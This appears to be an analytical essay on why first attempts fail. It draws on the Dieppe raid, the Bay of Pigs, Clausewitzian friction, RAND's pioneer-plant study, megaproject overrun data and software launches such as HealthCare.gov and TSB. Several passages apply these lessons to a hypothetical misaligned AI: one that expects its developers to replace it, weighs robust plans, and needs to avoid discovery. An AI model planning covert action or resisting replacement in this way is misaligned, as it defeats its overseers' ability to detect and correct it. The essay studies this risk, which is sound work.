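Less than two years later, the Allies landed in Normandy and held their ground. HistoryNet quotes Lord Louis Mountbatten, the senior officer most responsible for the raid, as claiming that "the battle of D-Day was won on the beaches of Dieppe". The Government of Canada has said more cautiously that the knowledge gained at Dieppe probably saved many lives in 1944.

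The two plans were certainly very different, as Stacey describes them.

| | Dieppe, August 1942 | Normandy, June 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Frontal attack on a fortified port | Open beaches, with prefabricated harbours to follow |
| Naval guns | Four destroyers for the main attack | A fleet including five battleships and 19 cruisers |
| Air attack | A brief attack by fighters armed with cannon | More than 11,000 tons of bombs in 24 hours |
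| Army guns during the approach | No comparable support | Self-propelled artillery firing from landing craft |
| Engineers | Exposed to fire while placing explosives | Armoured vehicles built for the job |

Critics reply that these lessons could have been learned without a disaster. Høiback quotes the historian Andrew Roberts, who thought even a lance corporal could have warned Mountbatten that such strong defences required far more naval and air support. The official report on the raid admitted that some of its lessons were old. The raid's naval commander had already recommended one of the most important, a permanent naval force for landings, after watching the training.

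*Did the Dieppe Raid provide the Allies with lessons* (MacGregor) is a printed debate in which even the writer arguing for the raid's value calls it "a bit of a stretch" to justify it as preparation for D-Day. His opponent, Stephen Thorne, cites the historian John Maker, who considers the landings in North Africa and Sicily a better source of lessons. Thorne also notes that the people who ordered the raid had a strong motive to find some benefit in it.

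Høiback suggests in reply that the lance corporal could also have told Hitler that the 1940 invasion of Norway was impossible because Britain controlled the sea, and told Douglas MacArthur that the beaches at Inchon ruled out his 1950 landing. Both operations succeeded. Objections that look obvious after a failure also apply to some operations that succeed, so a commander can't always use them to predict the outcome.

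Plans drawn up before Dieppe are the best evidence that the raid changed minds. Stacey examined a plan of 31 July 1942 for seizing a bridgehead around Le Havre if German morale broke. It emphasized surprise and made no provision for heavy naval or air bombardment, and Dwight Eisenhower was among those who signed it. A draft plan for a landing near Cherbourg was similar. According to Stacey, nobody proposed an assault without heavy bombardment again after Dieppe. He also thinks the naval commander's recommendation might have been forgotten if the raid had not confirmed it.

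It is therefore likely that the lessons were available before Dieppe but that the Allied commanders needed a failure to take them seriously. Normandy may not have depended on Dieppe, since the Allies made several other large landings between the two, and any of them might have persuaded the same commanders. But the raid suggests that some of what people learn from a failed first attempt is information they already had, and that a planner who weighed evidence better would have less need to fail first.

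### What the defenders learned

The Germans studied the Dieppe raid almost as carefully as the Allies did. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded in the west, had the captured plan translated and warned his staff that the enemy would do things differently next time. On 25 August he passed on Hitler's order to build 15,000 permanent fortifications along the coast that winter. Hitler had decided on a coastal wall before the raid, but Stacey thinks Dieppe strengthened his belief in it. The result in Normandy was a thin line of defences with little behind it, which might have stopped another raid like Dieppe but not an attack with far heavier support.

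The Germans also misunderstood what they had defeated. On the morning of the raid, a reconnaissance aircraft reported 26 ships off the English coast, their decks packed with troops. The only convoy the crew could have seen was 14 small merchant ships on a routine journey. Rundstedt's headquarters took this to mean that a full invasion was coming, and when the ships seemed to turn back, it concluded that the failure at Dieppe had caused the Allies to cancel the invasion. His chief of staff, General Kurt Zeitzler, signed a report to that effect.

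In September Colonel Ulrich Liss, head of the army's western intelligence branch, finished a detailed study showing that Dieppe had been only a raid. By then Zeitzler had become chief of the army's general staff, and Liss wrote to another general to ask whether he dared show Zeitzler the study. No copy of it has turned up.

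## Chance or ignorance: Clausewitz and the Bay of Pigs

A planner who weighed evidence better might have avoided the failure at Dieppe. But a stalled engine or a late message can ruin a plan even if the planner knew everything that could be known, so it matters whether ignorance or bad luck causes more failures.

### Friction, knowledge gaps and undecided facts

Clausewitz, who fought in the Napoleonic Wars, thought that war looks easy to people who have not seen it. In *On War*, Book One, chapter 7, he writes that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares a general to a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before nightfall, but finds no good horses at the next stop, then hilly country and a bad road, and is finally glad to find any bed at all. None of these difficulties is serious alone, but any of the thousands of people in an army can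 cause a delay, and the weather causes further accidents. Clausewitz calls the combined effect *friction*, which McRaven's principles are meant to limit. The only remedy Clausewitz names in the next chapter is an army's familiarity with war, which people making a first attempt don't have.

Clausewitz sometimes uses the word broadly enough to include bad information. A narrower meaning is more useful here:

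- *Friction* is the accidents and delays that remain even when the planner knows everything that anyone could have known beforehand.
- A *knowledge gap* is a fact that the plan depends on and that the planner lacks or has wrong, although somebody had it or could have found it out.
- An *undecided fact* does not exist yet, because the other side has not made up its mind. No spy can steal a decision before the enemy makes it, so the planner has to estimate it, influence it or prepare for several possibilities.

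The same event can involve both a knowledge gap and friction, as the dust cloud at Eagle Claw did. The pilots had never heard about such dust, and nobody could have forecast exactly where it would hang that night.

### Better information and the limits of forecasting

Barry Watts, a defence analyst and former Air Force officer, disagreed with some American military writers of the 1990s who expected sensors and computer networks to remove most friction. His *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996) traces friction to three sources. First, people have physical and mental limits, especially when tired and afraid. Second, the information a commander needs is scattered across many places, organizations and people, and some of it is out of date before anyone can collect it. Third, small differences in combat can grow into large ones.

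Watts uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that friction persists despite good technology. The coalition's easy victory is consistent with this, because he thinks a commander needs only to suffer less friction than the enemy. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, takes a similar view of newer technology, including autonomous systems. Such technology seems to reduce some kinds of friction, but it amplifies others and may add new ones.

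Some of Watts's sources of friction would affect an AI planner less than a human one. An AI would not get tired or frightened, and many copies of it might pool information faster than a human headquarters can. But the growth of small differences into large ones would affect it as much as it affects human planners.

The historian Alan Beyerchen examines that growth in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992). In a *linear* system, effects are proportional to their causes, and an analyst can study the parts separately and add up the results. In a nonlinear system, at least one of those conditions fails. Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz understood every war as nonlinear long before mathematicians had developed the terms for it. Clausewitz wanted a theory that would hover between passion, chance and policy like an object suspended between three magnets. A real pendulum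 released twice from almost the same point above three magnets can come to rest over a different magnet each time.

Beyerchen also quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's distinction between stable systems, where a tiny change now makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable ones, where it can make a large difference within a limited time.

A short sum shows how this restricts forecasting. Suppose a forecast is useless once it is wrong by about a kilometre, and the error doubles at every step. A starting error of one metre becomes 1,024 metres after ten steps. If the planner measures the starting point a thousand times more accurately, to a millimetre, the gain is

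extra steps = log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

so the forecast lasts about 20 steps instead of ten. Another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. If the error instead grew by a fixed fraction of its starting size at each step, measuring a thousand times better would make the forecast last about a thousand times longer.

Beyerchen's argument is mainly about how to read Clausewitz and gives no doubling rate for battles. Much in war is quite predictable, such as how far a ship can sail or how many shells it carries. The calculation also applies to a planner who makes one forecast at the start and never corrects it.

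### From guerrilla teams to an invasion

In April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles, recruited and trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. The GW Hatchet's *Gelman houses last surviving copy of Bay of Pigs document* (1998) puts the losses at 114 dead and about 1,200 captured. Two official inquiries followed. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, interviewed about 125 agency employees for *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*. The Cuba Study Group (1961), a panel under General Maxwell Taylor, conducted the other inquiry and reported to President John F. Kennedy.

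According to Kirkpatrick, the operation began in March 1960, when President Dwight Eisenhower approved a $4.4 million plan to send trained exiles into Cuba to organize guerrillas over many months. Progress was slow. For much of that autumn, the project had only one boat regularly available, and after the first air drop Castro's men captured and executed an agent. Meanwhile, Castro received at least 30,000 tons of weapons from the Soviet bloc. In November the CIA turned the exiles into a conventional landing force, and the cost eventually passed $46 million.

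The Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the new plan in early February 1961. The exiles were to land at Trinidad, a town on the south coast near the Escambray Mountains. The Joint Chiefs thought the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". By later accounts, the general who led the assessment meant a chance of about 30%, but the written assessment included no number, so readers could take the phrase as encouragement.

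The assessment also contained serious warnings. Without a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban Army could eventually crush the beachhead. The shipping plan had no margin for mistakes, and the exile riflemen had never practised an amphibious landing. The assessors had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight. Their list of Castro's aircraft included no jets, and they warned that the planned air strikes could fail if he had any.

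Kennedy, who had taken office in January, found the plan too openly American. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which covers the official documents on Cuba, reports that he asked for something less conspicuous on 11 March. Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles west of Trinidad. The site was sparsely populated swampland, but it had an airstrip suitable for B-26 bombers, so air attacks could appear to come from inside Cuba. The Joint Chiefs called the new plan feasible, although they preferred Trinidad and warned that the remote location might limit popular support.

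The move also left the brigade without a refuge. Under the Trinidad plan, a defeated force was supposed to escape into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas, which had made the risk more acceptable to Kennedy. On 29 March he asked whether the exiles could still do this. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the project, replied that they would have to be withdrawn by sea. The Study Group nevertheless concluded that belief in a guerrilla retreat had greatly influenced the president and his advisers when they approved the operation.

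The retreat was also unlikely to work because, according to the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961), the brigade as a whole never trained for guerrilla warfare. About 375 of the earliest recruits had received more than 13 weeks of instruction in it. The brigade's three senior officers discussed retreating deeper into the swamp and admitted that this might fail if the enemy pressed them closely, but they refused to consider evacuation.

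Kennedy kept the right to cancel until the last day. On 13 April the brigade's chief military adviser, a Marine colonel who had been with the troops in Guatemala, reported that his confidence in them had increased. The State Department says his report largely settled Kennedy's doubts.

### Three days in April

On 15 April eight exile B-26s attacked three Cuban airfields. Photographs suggested that they had destroyed half of Castro's air force, and the CIA planned further strikes for dawn on the 17th, the day of the landing. But the first raid warned Castro, and his police arrested tens of thousands of suspected opponents.

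The evening before the landing, Kennedy cancelled the dawn strikes. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was worried about their effect on a debate at the United Nations. He offered to let Bissell and the CIA's deputy director telephone the president, but they declined. Kirkpatrick found that the project's chiefs had already warned Bissell that cancellation would mean disaster.

The troops got ashore against light opposition. The Cuba Study Group describes a chain of causes that then led the brigade to run out of ammunition. Trouble with the boats' outboard motors and one battalion's apparent lethargy delayed the unloading of the freighter *Houston*. At about 9:30 a.m. Castro's aircraft attacked, and the brigade lost the *Houston* and the *Rio Escondido*, which had ten days of reserve ammunition aboard. The remaining ships put to sea. Two freighters were supposed to stop 50 miles out, but they kept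 going until the US Navy caught up with them, one 110 miles south of Cuba and the other 218. On the beach, the exiles used up ammunition too quickly, as inexperienced troops often do.

Castro's most effective aircraft were a few T-33s, American-built jet trainers that easily outmatched the B-26s. On 19 April Kennedy allowed US Navy jets to protect one last exile air attack for an hour. The order used local time, but clocks at the bombers' base in Nicaragua differed by an hour from those at the beach. The bombers arrived before the jets were ready, and Castro's planes broke up the attack. The brigade's resistance ended that afternoon.

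### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Main class | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No organized resistance ready to join the brigade | Knowledge gap | The CIA's own intelligence reports showed this |
| No good route to the mountains | Knowledge gap | Any map showed it, and Bissell had told Kennedy |
| Danger from the T-33s | Knowledge gap | The Joint Chiefs had warned that jets could defeat the strikes |
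| Cancelled dawn strikes | Knowledge gap | The project's chiefs knew the likely effect |
| Castro's mass arrests | Undecided fact | His police had already shown that they could round up opponents |
| Motor trouble, runaway freighters, mistimed air cover | Friction | Nobody could have predicted these particular accidents |

The cancelled strikes are a mixed case. Kennedy's choice was an undecided fact for the brigade, because even people on one's own side can decide late. The fact Kennedy lacked was how badly a landing force needs control of the air, and Kirkpatrick suspected nobody had explained this clearly to the president. The runaway freighters are also a mixed case, since the Cuba Study Group thought putting Americans aboard might have stopped them from fleeing.

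Deseret News' *Secret document blames CIA for Bay of Pigs* reports that many CIA officials and Cuban exiles blamed the defeat on the cancelled strikes. Kirkpatrick warned against accepting this too quickly, because 1,500 men faced an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000, and might have lost eventually even with the strikes. An intelligence estimate in the final plan put the number of insurgents at nearly 7,000 but described their groups as small and badly armed. The CIA had arms and equipment ready for 30,000 volunteers, who would have had to get past Castro's army unarmed and wade through the swamp to collect them.

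Defenders of the plan replied that nobody had tested the idea of an uprising, because the beachhead collapsed before one could start. The mass arrests are evidence against this defense, though not proof, since a longer fight might have encouraged more people to join. But the Joint Chiefs had said in February, before the invasion, that the exiles would eventually lose without an uprising or reinforcements. The air strikes and accidents probably affected how quickly the brigade lost more than whether it lost.

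The investigators in each inquiry had a reason to favour particular conclusions. The Study Group included Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. Kirkpatrick did not evaluate decisions made outside the CIA, and Bissell disputed his findings in a long reply. Investigators also find it easier to identify an ignored report than to show that a plan failed through bad luck. Even so, the most important missing facts were in documents the government already had.

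A better reasoner could have avoided much of this without learning anything new. It could have noticed that the move to the swamp removed the fallback, and that the brigade was supposed to create the resistance movement it needed for support. Reasoning would have helped less with the T-33s. A planner could have deduced that the jets mattered, but would have needed agents or photographs to learn how many could fly and what weapons they carried. Castro's response was even harder to predict, though a careful planner might have guessed it from his record. Nobody in Washington could have worked out which outboard motor would fail, although they could have worked out that some probably would.

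The planners were under pressure to act soon, so their failure to use what they knew was not simply a lack of intelligence. Kirkpatrick describes an overworked staff, restless volunteers, a Guatemalan government that wanted the exiles out and a rainy season about to begin. The Cuba Study Group record *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961* (1961) mentions the pressure on Kennedy to use the brigade soon or disband it. An AI that expected its developers to replace it might be under similar pressure, however well it reasoned.

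### Plans that can survive bad luck

People who expect an AI to do better can reply that a good planner does not need to predict every accident. A plan can be stable in the way that a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. In the earlier calculation, someone who checked the position every five steps and corrected the error back to one metre would never be wrong by more than 32 metres, however long the journey. The Bay of Pigs planners could have spread the *Rio Escondido*'s ammunition across several ships and given the two freighters radios and officers who answered to the commander. A much larger force would have been even less sensitive to accidents. In a discussion of Cuba in March 1960, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reportedly said that 50,000 American troops were available, and broken motors would probably not have stopped an invasion of that size.

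Kennedy did not want an openly American invasion, and the Cuba Study Group traced many of the plan's weaknesses to the effort to hide the US role. The exiles flew old B-26s because many countries had them. They flew from Nicaragua, so far away that a bomber needed about nine hours to return for a second mission. No Americans sailed on the freighters. These measures weakened the plan without keeping the operation secret, since newspapers had been reporting on the preparations for months. The planners did conceal the landing site. The CIA's *Informational Memorandum* on Castro's later remarks reports that he knew when the invasion would come but not where.

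The reply is good when a robust plan exists and the planner has the resources to carry it out. A misaligned AI could compare many plans and reject those that relied on a single ship or a single guess about public opinion. But spare equipment and extra helpers would also make the AI easier to discover, just as extra helicopters would have made Eagle Claw easier to discover.

Corrections also have to come in time, while the opponent is making corrections too. The US Navy found the missing freighters, and the one carrying ammunition rejoined the other ships at 6:16 p.m. on 18 April, almost 33 hours after the air attack. By the time the crews had moved its cargo into smaller vessels, the convoy could no longer reach the beach before daylight. Its commander wanted protection from the US Navy, and CIA headquarters called off the trip without asking Kennedy for it.

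## First-of-a-kind plants and other large engineering projects

The Bay of Pigs planners had to correct their mistakes while Castro's forces were attacking. Engineers building a new kind of chemical plant have no enemy, so if opponents caused most first-attempt failures, these plants should usually work the first time.

*First-of-a-kind plants* are the first full-scale facilities to use a new process or design. The best data on how they perform come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) studied 44 plants that 34 companies had built in the United States and Canada, mostly in the 1970s. The plants turned raw materials into chemicals, fuels and metals, and many were the first of their kind.

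RAND asked companies for plants with at least some new technology, but also accepted a few standard ones for comparison. It told the companies not to choose a plant just because its cost or output had been far from the plan. The companies still made the final choice, and RAND left out another 14 plants because important data were missing. The sample contains only finished plants, so it doesn't show how many projects owners abandoned during design.

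### Counting what was new

Merrow and colleagues divided each plant into process steps that change the material chemically or physically. They counted the steps that used technology no commercial plant had used before. The average plant had five to six steps, of which 1.7 were new.

They also asked how much the designers knew about the flows through the plant. Engineers size the equipment using *heat and mass balances*, equations for the energy and material entering and leaving each step. They can take the numbers from a working plant or calculate them from theory. On average, 54% of the equations relied on data from earlier plants.

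Companies usually plan for a plant to produce 85–95% of its design capacity. RAND measured output in the seventh to twelfth months after start-up, to exclude ordinary start-up problems. The 43 plants with usable records averaged 72% of design capacity; 22 produced less than 85%, and ten produced half or less. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94%, compared with 66% for the rest.

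RAND's formula for output, as a percentage of design capacity, is

output = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of new steps, and B is the percentage of the balance equations based on earlier plants. W is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of the trouble they had with waste handling during development. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases. With B at 54 and W at 2, close to the averages, the formula gives these results:

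| New steps | Liquids or gases | Solids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 77% |
| 1 | 86% | 68% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 57% | 39% |

The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in output among the 43 plants, with a typical error of about nine percentage points. It would probably be less accurate for other plants, because RAND chose its four variables from more than 20 candidates and checked the fit on the same plants.

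### Novelty mattered more than complexity

Once Merrow and colleagues had allowed for the number of new steps in a plant, the total number of steps made no difference to output. Counting the places where a plant joined proven steps in a new combination didn't improve their formula for predicting output either. The plants' problems came more from untried steps than from the length of the process or the way its steps were combined. Raids may be different, since the aircraft for Son Tay all worked well separately but still needed long practice to fly together.

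The balance equations are the most direct evidence on whether theory can replace experience. According to the formula, a plant whose designers took every balance from working plants would produce 33 percentage points more of its capacity than one whose designers calculated them all. The 15 plants that processed solids, whose behaviour engineers understood less well than that of liquids and gases, averaged 49% of capacity, while the others averaged 84%. These results suggest that the theory of the time was a poor substitute for data, especially where it was weakest, though better theory might have helped.

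New technology also made costs harder to predict. Even after RAND removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and deliberate changes to a plant's size or products, estimates made during research and development averaged only 49% of the final cost. The average rose as the design progressed, reaching 93% for the last estimates. Each additional 10% of the estimated cost that went on unproven technology lowered the estimate by about three percentage points of the final cost. An estimate that would otherwise have been 90% of the final cost would be about 75% if half of it went on unproven technology, so the owner would pay a third more than the estimate instead of a ninth more.

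Many of the surprises looked obvious afterwards. RAND gives typical remarks, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete," and reports of somebody having found the troublesome substance in the raw material years before. A better-informed planner might have caught some of these problems. But Merrow and colleagues thought people would always have a limited ability to foresee problems in complicated new systems, and that a highly innovative project that ran smoothly had been lucky as well as skilful.

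Planners could predict that there would be trouble, though not where, because all four variables in the formula are available before the owner has spent much money. Many owners could also have reduced the risk by trying new steps separately instead of putting several into one plant. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), a later RAND study of 52 very large civilian projects, similarly advised sponsors to ask whether they needed new technology at all.

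### Late, expensive and working

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor who studies large projects, has compiled a much larger database, which includes thousands of roads, dams, railways and power stations. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports his finding that 8.5% of projects meet their original estimates of cost and time, and that only 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. By 2026 the database had grown from about 16,000 projects to more than 22,000, and his colleague Alexander Budzier still put the share that meet all three targets at about 0.5%, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

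Most of the other 99.5% have not failed as a raid fails, since a bridge that opens a month late still carries traffic. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the costs of 11,011 projects and found that 5,596 of them, or 51%, went over budget. Nearly half therefore met their budgets, so if the samples are similar, lateness explains much of why so few meet both targets. Most of these projects were also not first attempts. The database is more useful for comparing kinds of project:

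| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | More than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the differences to *modularity*, which means building from standard units that work largely independently. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so its builders can learn from the early panels, and a faulty one does little harm. The researchers describe most nuclear power stations as *bespoke*, or designed for one place and purpose. Each Olympic host city also starts with little experience of its own.

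The explanation is plausible, but their statistical test of it is weak. They ranked 23 project types by average overrun, noticed that the best ones looked modular, and classified the top four as modular. They then tested whether those four had smaller overruns than the other 19. Because they chose the groups after seeing the results, some difference was guaranteed. Solar and nuclear projects also differ in size, regulation and the consequences of an accident.

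Other definitions of failure depend more on whether the project works. ITA in Review, an arbitration journal, reports Merrow's later finding that only 22% of very large oil and gas projects succeeded. His failures include projects with large overruns and projects that produced less than half their planned output in the first year. By that output standard, roughly a quarter of the plants in the 1981 study failed, even though RAND gave them six months to settle down first. Many of their owners permanently lowered the output they expected, and most lost money on them. By contrast, McKinsey's *Megaprojects* says several famous projects, including Hong Kong's metro, worked as intended, although their later expansions were delayed.

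### Two reactors at Vogtle

Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle nuclear power station in Georgia were the first American reactors of a design called the AP1000. Together they cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion, and both entered service about seven years late.

Unit 3 first sustained a chain reaction in March 2023 and began commercial operation 21 weeks later. Unit 4 took 11 weeks between the same two milestones in 2024, despite an earlier problem with one of its coolant pumps. Unit 3 had also waited about 15 months between the end of its main hot test and fuel loading, partly because workers had to redo faulty electrical work, while Unit 4 waited less than four. The same organization built the two units side by side, so some of the improvement came from having a trained workforce on site.

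The Vogtle reactors were not the first AP1000s in the world. China started one up in 2018, but Vogtle's builders had begun pouring concrete for theirs in 2013, too early to learn from it. Merrow and colleagues had expected follow-on plants to do much better, but only if the second plant came after the first had started up, its designers learned from the first, and nobody added unnecessary improvements. Flyvbjerg and colleagues are less hopeful about nuclear power. They say its costs have generally risen as countries built more of it.

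An overrun can also end in complete failure. In 2017, the owners of two more AP1000s under construction in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Unlike Vogtle's owners, they were no longer willing to pay for the corrections.

### Three that worked first time

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one. The bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another to create enough material for an explosive chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had measured how uranium behaved close to that point, and had repeatedly fired the gun with ordinary uranium that could not explode. A full test would also have used up nearly all their enriched uranium.

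The Los Alamos scientists had planned a gun design for plutonium similar to the one for their uranium bomb. In 1944 they measured plutonium made in a reactor and found that it released too many stray neutrons, which would start the reaction early and blow the bomb apart before most of its energy was released. Some of them had suspected this might happen, but they needed a sample to find out how serious it was. They abandoned the plutonium gun and designed a bomb that squeezed the plutonium with explosives. They were much less sure of this design, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 before using it. The same people, working from the same theory, were confident enough in the uranium gun to use it without a full test.

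Earlier missions had tested much of what the Apollo 11 Moon landing in July 1969 required. Apollo 8 had taken a crew around the Moon, Apollo 9 had tried out the lunar lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Robotic landers had shown that the ground could support a spacecraft. The final descent, the time on the surface and the take-off were still new.

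The Apollo program had failures before the first Moon landing, including the Apollo 1 fire and an uncrewed flight on which two engines shut down early. Rehearsal also helped. About two weeks before the landing, controllers in a simulation wrongly called off a descent because of a computer alarm, so they wrote out which alarms they could safely ignore. Similar alarms went off during the real descent, and controllers told the crew to continue.

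The James Webb Space Telescope launched folded up on 25 December 2021 and opened over the following two weeks, on its way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. By NASA's count, there were 344 places where a single failure could have ruined the mission. If each had independently had a 99.9% chance of working, the telescope would have had only a 71% chance of success (0.999^344). At 99.99% each, it would have had a 97% chance. One success isn't enough to tell which figure was closer, but it suggests the parts were extremely reliable.

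Engineers prepared for the James Webb Space Telescope's successful deployment by folding and unfolding its sunshield on the ground, where it tore in one practice and lost screws in a later test. No chamber was big enough to test the whole telescope, fully open, in a cold vacuum like that of space. During the deployment in space, controllers paused to study the power supply and the temperature of some motors before tightening the sunshield. They could wait because nobody was trying to exploit the delay.

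The James Webb Space Telescope launched more than a decade late and, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 450% over budget. Its overrun was among the worst, yet it worked the first time. Some of the extra money and time went into finding faults while people could still reach them, so a planner who can accept a large overrun may be more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

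Apollo, Webb and the atomic bomb all had enormous budgets and used physics their designers understood well, with parts tested separately or on earlier missions. Apollo and Webb had no opponent who could interfere with the machinery, and by August 1945 Japan could do little to stop a single bomber. It is less clear that all three projects had ample time, since the bomb's designers worked under wartime pressure, but even they could abandon a bad design and start another.

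These conditions make success more likely but don't guarantee it. The Hubble Space Telescope met them too, but it launched in 1990 with a main mirror that had the wrong shape. The makers had relied on an incorrectly assembled measuring device. Two other tests had shown the error, but the makers trusted the faulty device more, and nobody tested the complete telescope's focus on the ground. Astronauts fitted corrective optics in 1993, which they could do only because Hubble was in low Earth orbit.

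## Launches of large software systems

Some large software systems have failed within hours of going live, even though their parts had passed tests. Software should still be easier to get right on the first attempt than a space telescope, because developers can copy a program freely, run it thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and repair it without sending astronauts.

### Why tests of the parts miss the problem

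One reason is load. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one computer handles them in turn. The average time a request takes is

time = s / (1 − u)

where s is the time the computer needs for one request and u is the fraction of its capacity in use. At half capacity a request takes twice as long as it would alone, at 90% ten times as long, and at 99% a hundred times. Above 100% the queue grows until people give up or the system crashes, and people who keep reloading the page make it longer. A system that ran smoothly at half capacity can therefore fail when the number of users merely doubles.

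Real data cause other problems, because test records tend to be tidy, while real ones have missing dates, duplicate names and unexpected values. Misunderstandings between teams are also hard to find in advance. Each team tests its component against its own idea of what the other components will send, so if two teams have different ideas, both components pass their tests but fail when combined. With n teams, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could misunderstand each other, which is 45 pairs for 10 teams and 528 for 33, although many pairs never need to exchange anything.

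If everyone switches to the new system at once and the old one is no longer available, the developers face all these faults together and have to fix them while customers wait.

### HealthCare.gov

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in 36 states could buy private health insurance under President Barack Obama's health reform. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog of the US health department, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors about the launch. About 250,000 people were on the site at once, which the government's chief technology officer said was five times the expected number. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

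The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. One of them, QSSI, built the login system with too little capacity because it did not know that every visitor would have to log in before looking at insurance plans.

The login fault also hid worse ones, because programmers had to log in to the site to find its other errors and often couldn't. Once they got in, they found that the main software sometimes queried its database more than 100 times for an operation that needed one or two queries. Adding computers could only partly make up for this.

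A test of the whole system might have revealed these problems, but the components arrived too late for CMS to run one. There were many other warnings. In July, an early, fairly simple part of the site had 105 defects a week after it was due to launch. Five days before the opening, a limited test showed that the site could support far fewer users than planned, and a contractor flew in equipment to double its capacity. Yet managers never seriously discussed a delay. One technical official regarded the launch itself as a test, and some staff believed that the law required the site to open on 1 October, although it only required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January.

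Three weeks later the government brought in new leaders and engineers from technology companies. They put the contractors under one coordinator and bought tools to monitor the site. Until then, monitoring had been so poor that the team often learned of outages from CNN. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. It could then handle over 35,000 users at once, far fewer than had tried to use it at once on the first day. When it was full, a "waiting room" page held visitors back. By the end of March, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The project recovered from its failed launch in part because nobody was trying to stop the repair.

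### TSB

TSB, a British bank, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move its customers to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell had moved other banks onto the Spanish version, so the British one was more a modified design than a new one, but the changes were large, and Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, relied on 85 outside suppliers.

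TSB moved most of its services and customer data over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The Financial Conduct Authority later fined the bank, and its *Final Notice* (2022) describes how the problems spread. When online banking failed, customers telephoned, which overloaded phone lines that had faults of their own. People then queued in branches, where the computers were also slow. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Service did not return to normal until 10 December.

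TSB had two data centres that were supposed to share the work. The FCA concluded that a test with both running would probably have exposed a configuration fault that later blocked online banking. But FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that SABIS had recommended testing only one, to avoid interrupting cash machines. The people who cut the test overlooked the risk that a fault would go undetected without it.

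TSB had already put a few services on the new platform, which could have served as a rehearsal. But those services were simpler and involved fewer suppliers, and an audit of them did not make that limitation clear. TSB also accepted letters in which important suppliers mostly said they intended to be ready, with work still outstanding.

Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, concluded that the bank "went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete". Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds* quotes this conclusion and the TSB chairman's reply that the investigation did not give the full picture. The FCA's findings support the law firm on the main points.

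TSB could not go back to the Lloyds system after a major failure. Its emergency instructions covered only the first 48 hours, and its drills assumed that staff would solve any problem within days. The bank told the FCA that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought trouble on this scale was possible. The failure cost TSB £330 million, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019).

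A large organisation can successfully switch to a new system all at once. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) describes how Emirates NBD, a bank in Dubai, did this in 2009 with its branches, cash machines, call centres and online banking. A merger had doubled the size of the project, but it finished only 7% late and 18% over budget. Its managers had divided the work into separate modules, resisted changes to the plan and judged every activity by whether it helped the bank prepare for the switch.

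### Old code in a new rocket

Developers often reuse software because it has already worked, but it may contain an assumption that is true only of the old system. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket's two identical units for measuring its motion both ran software inherited from the Ariane 4.

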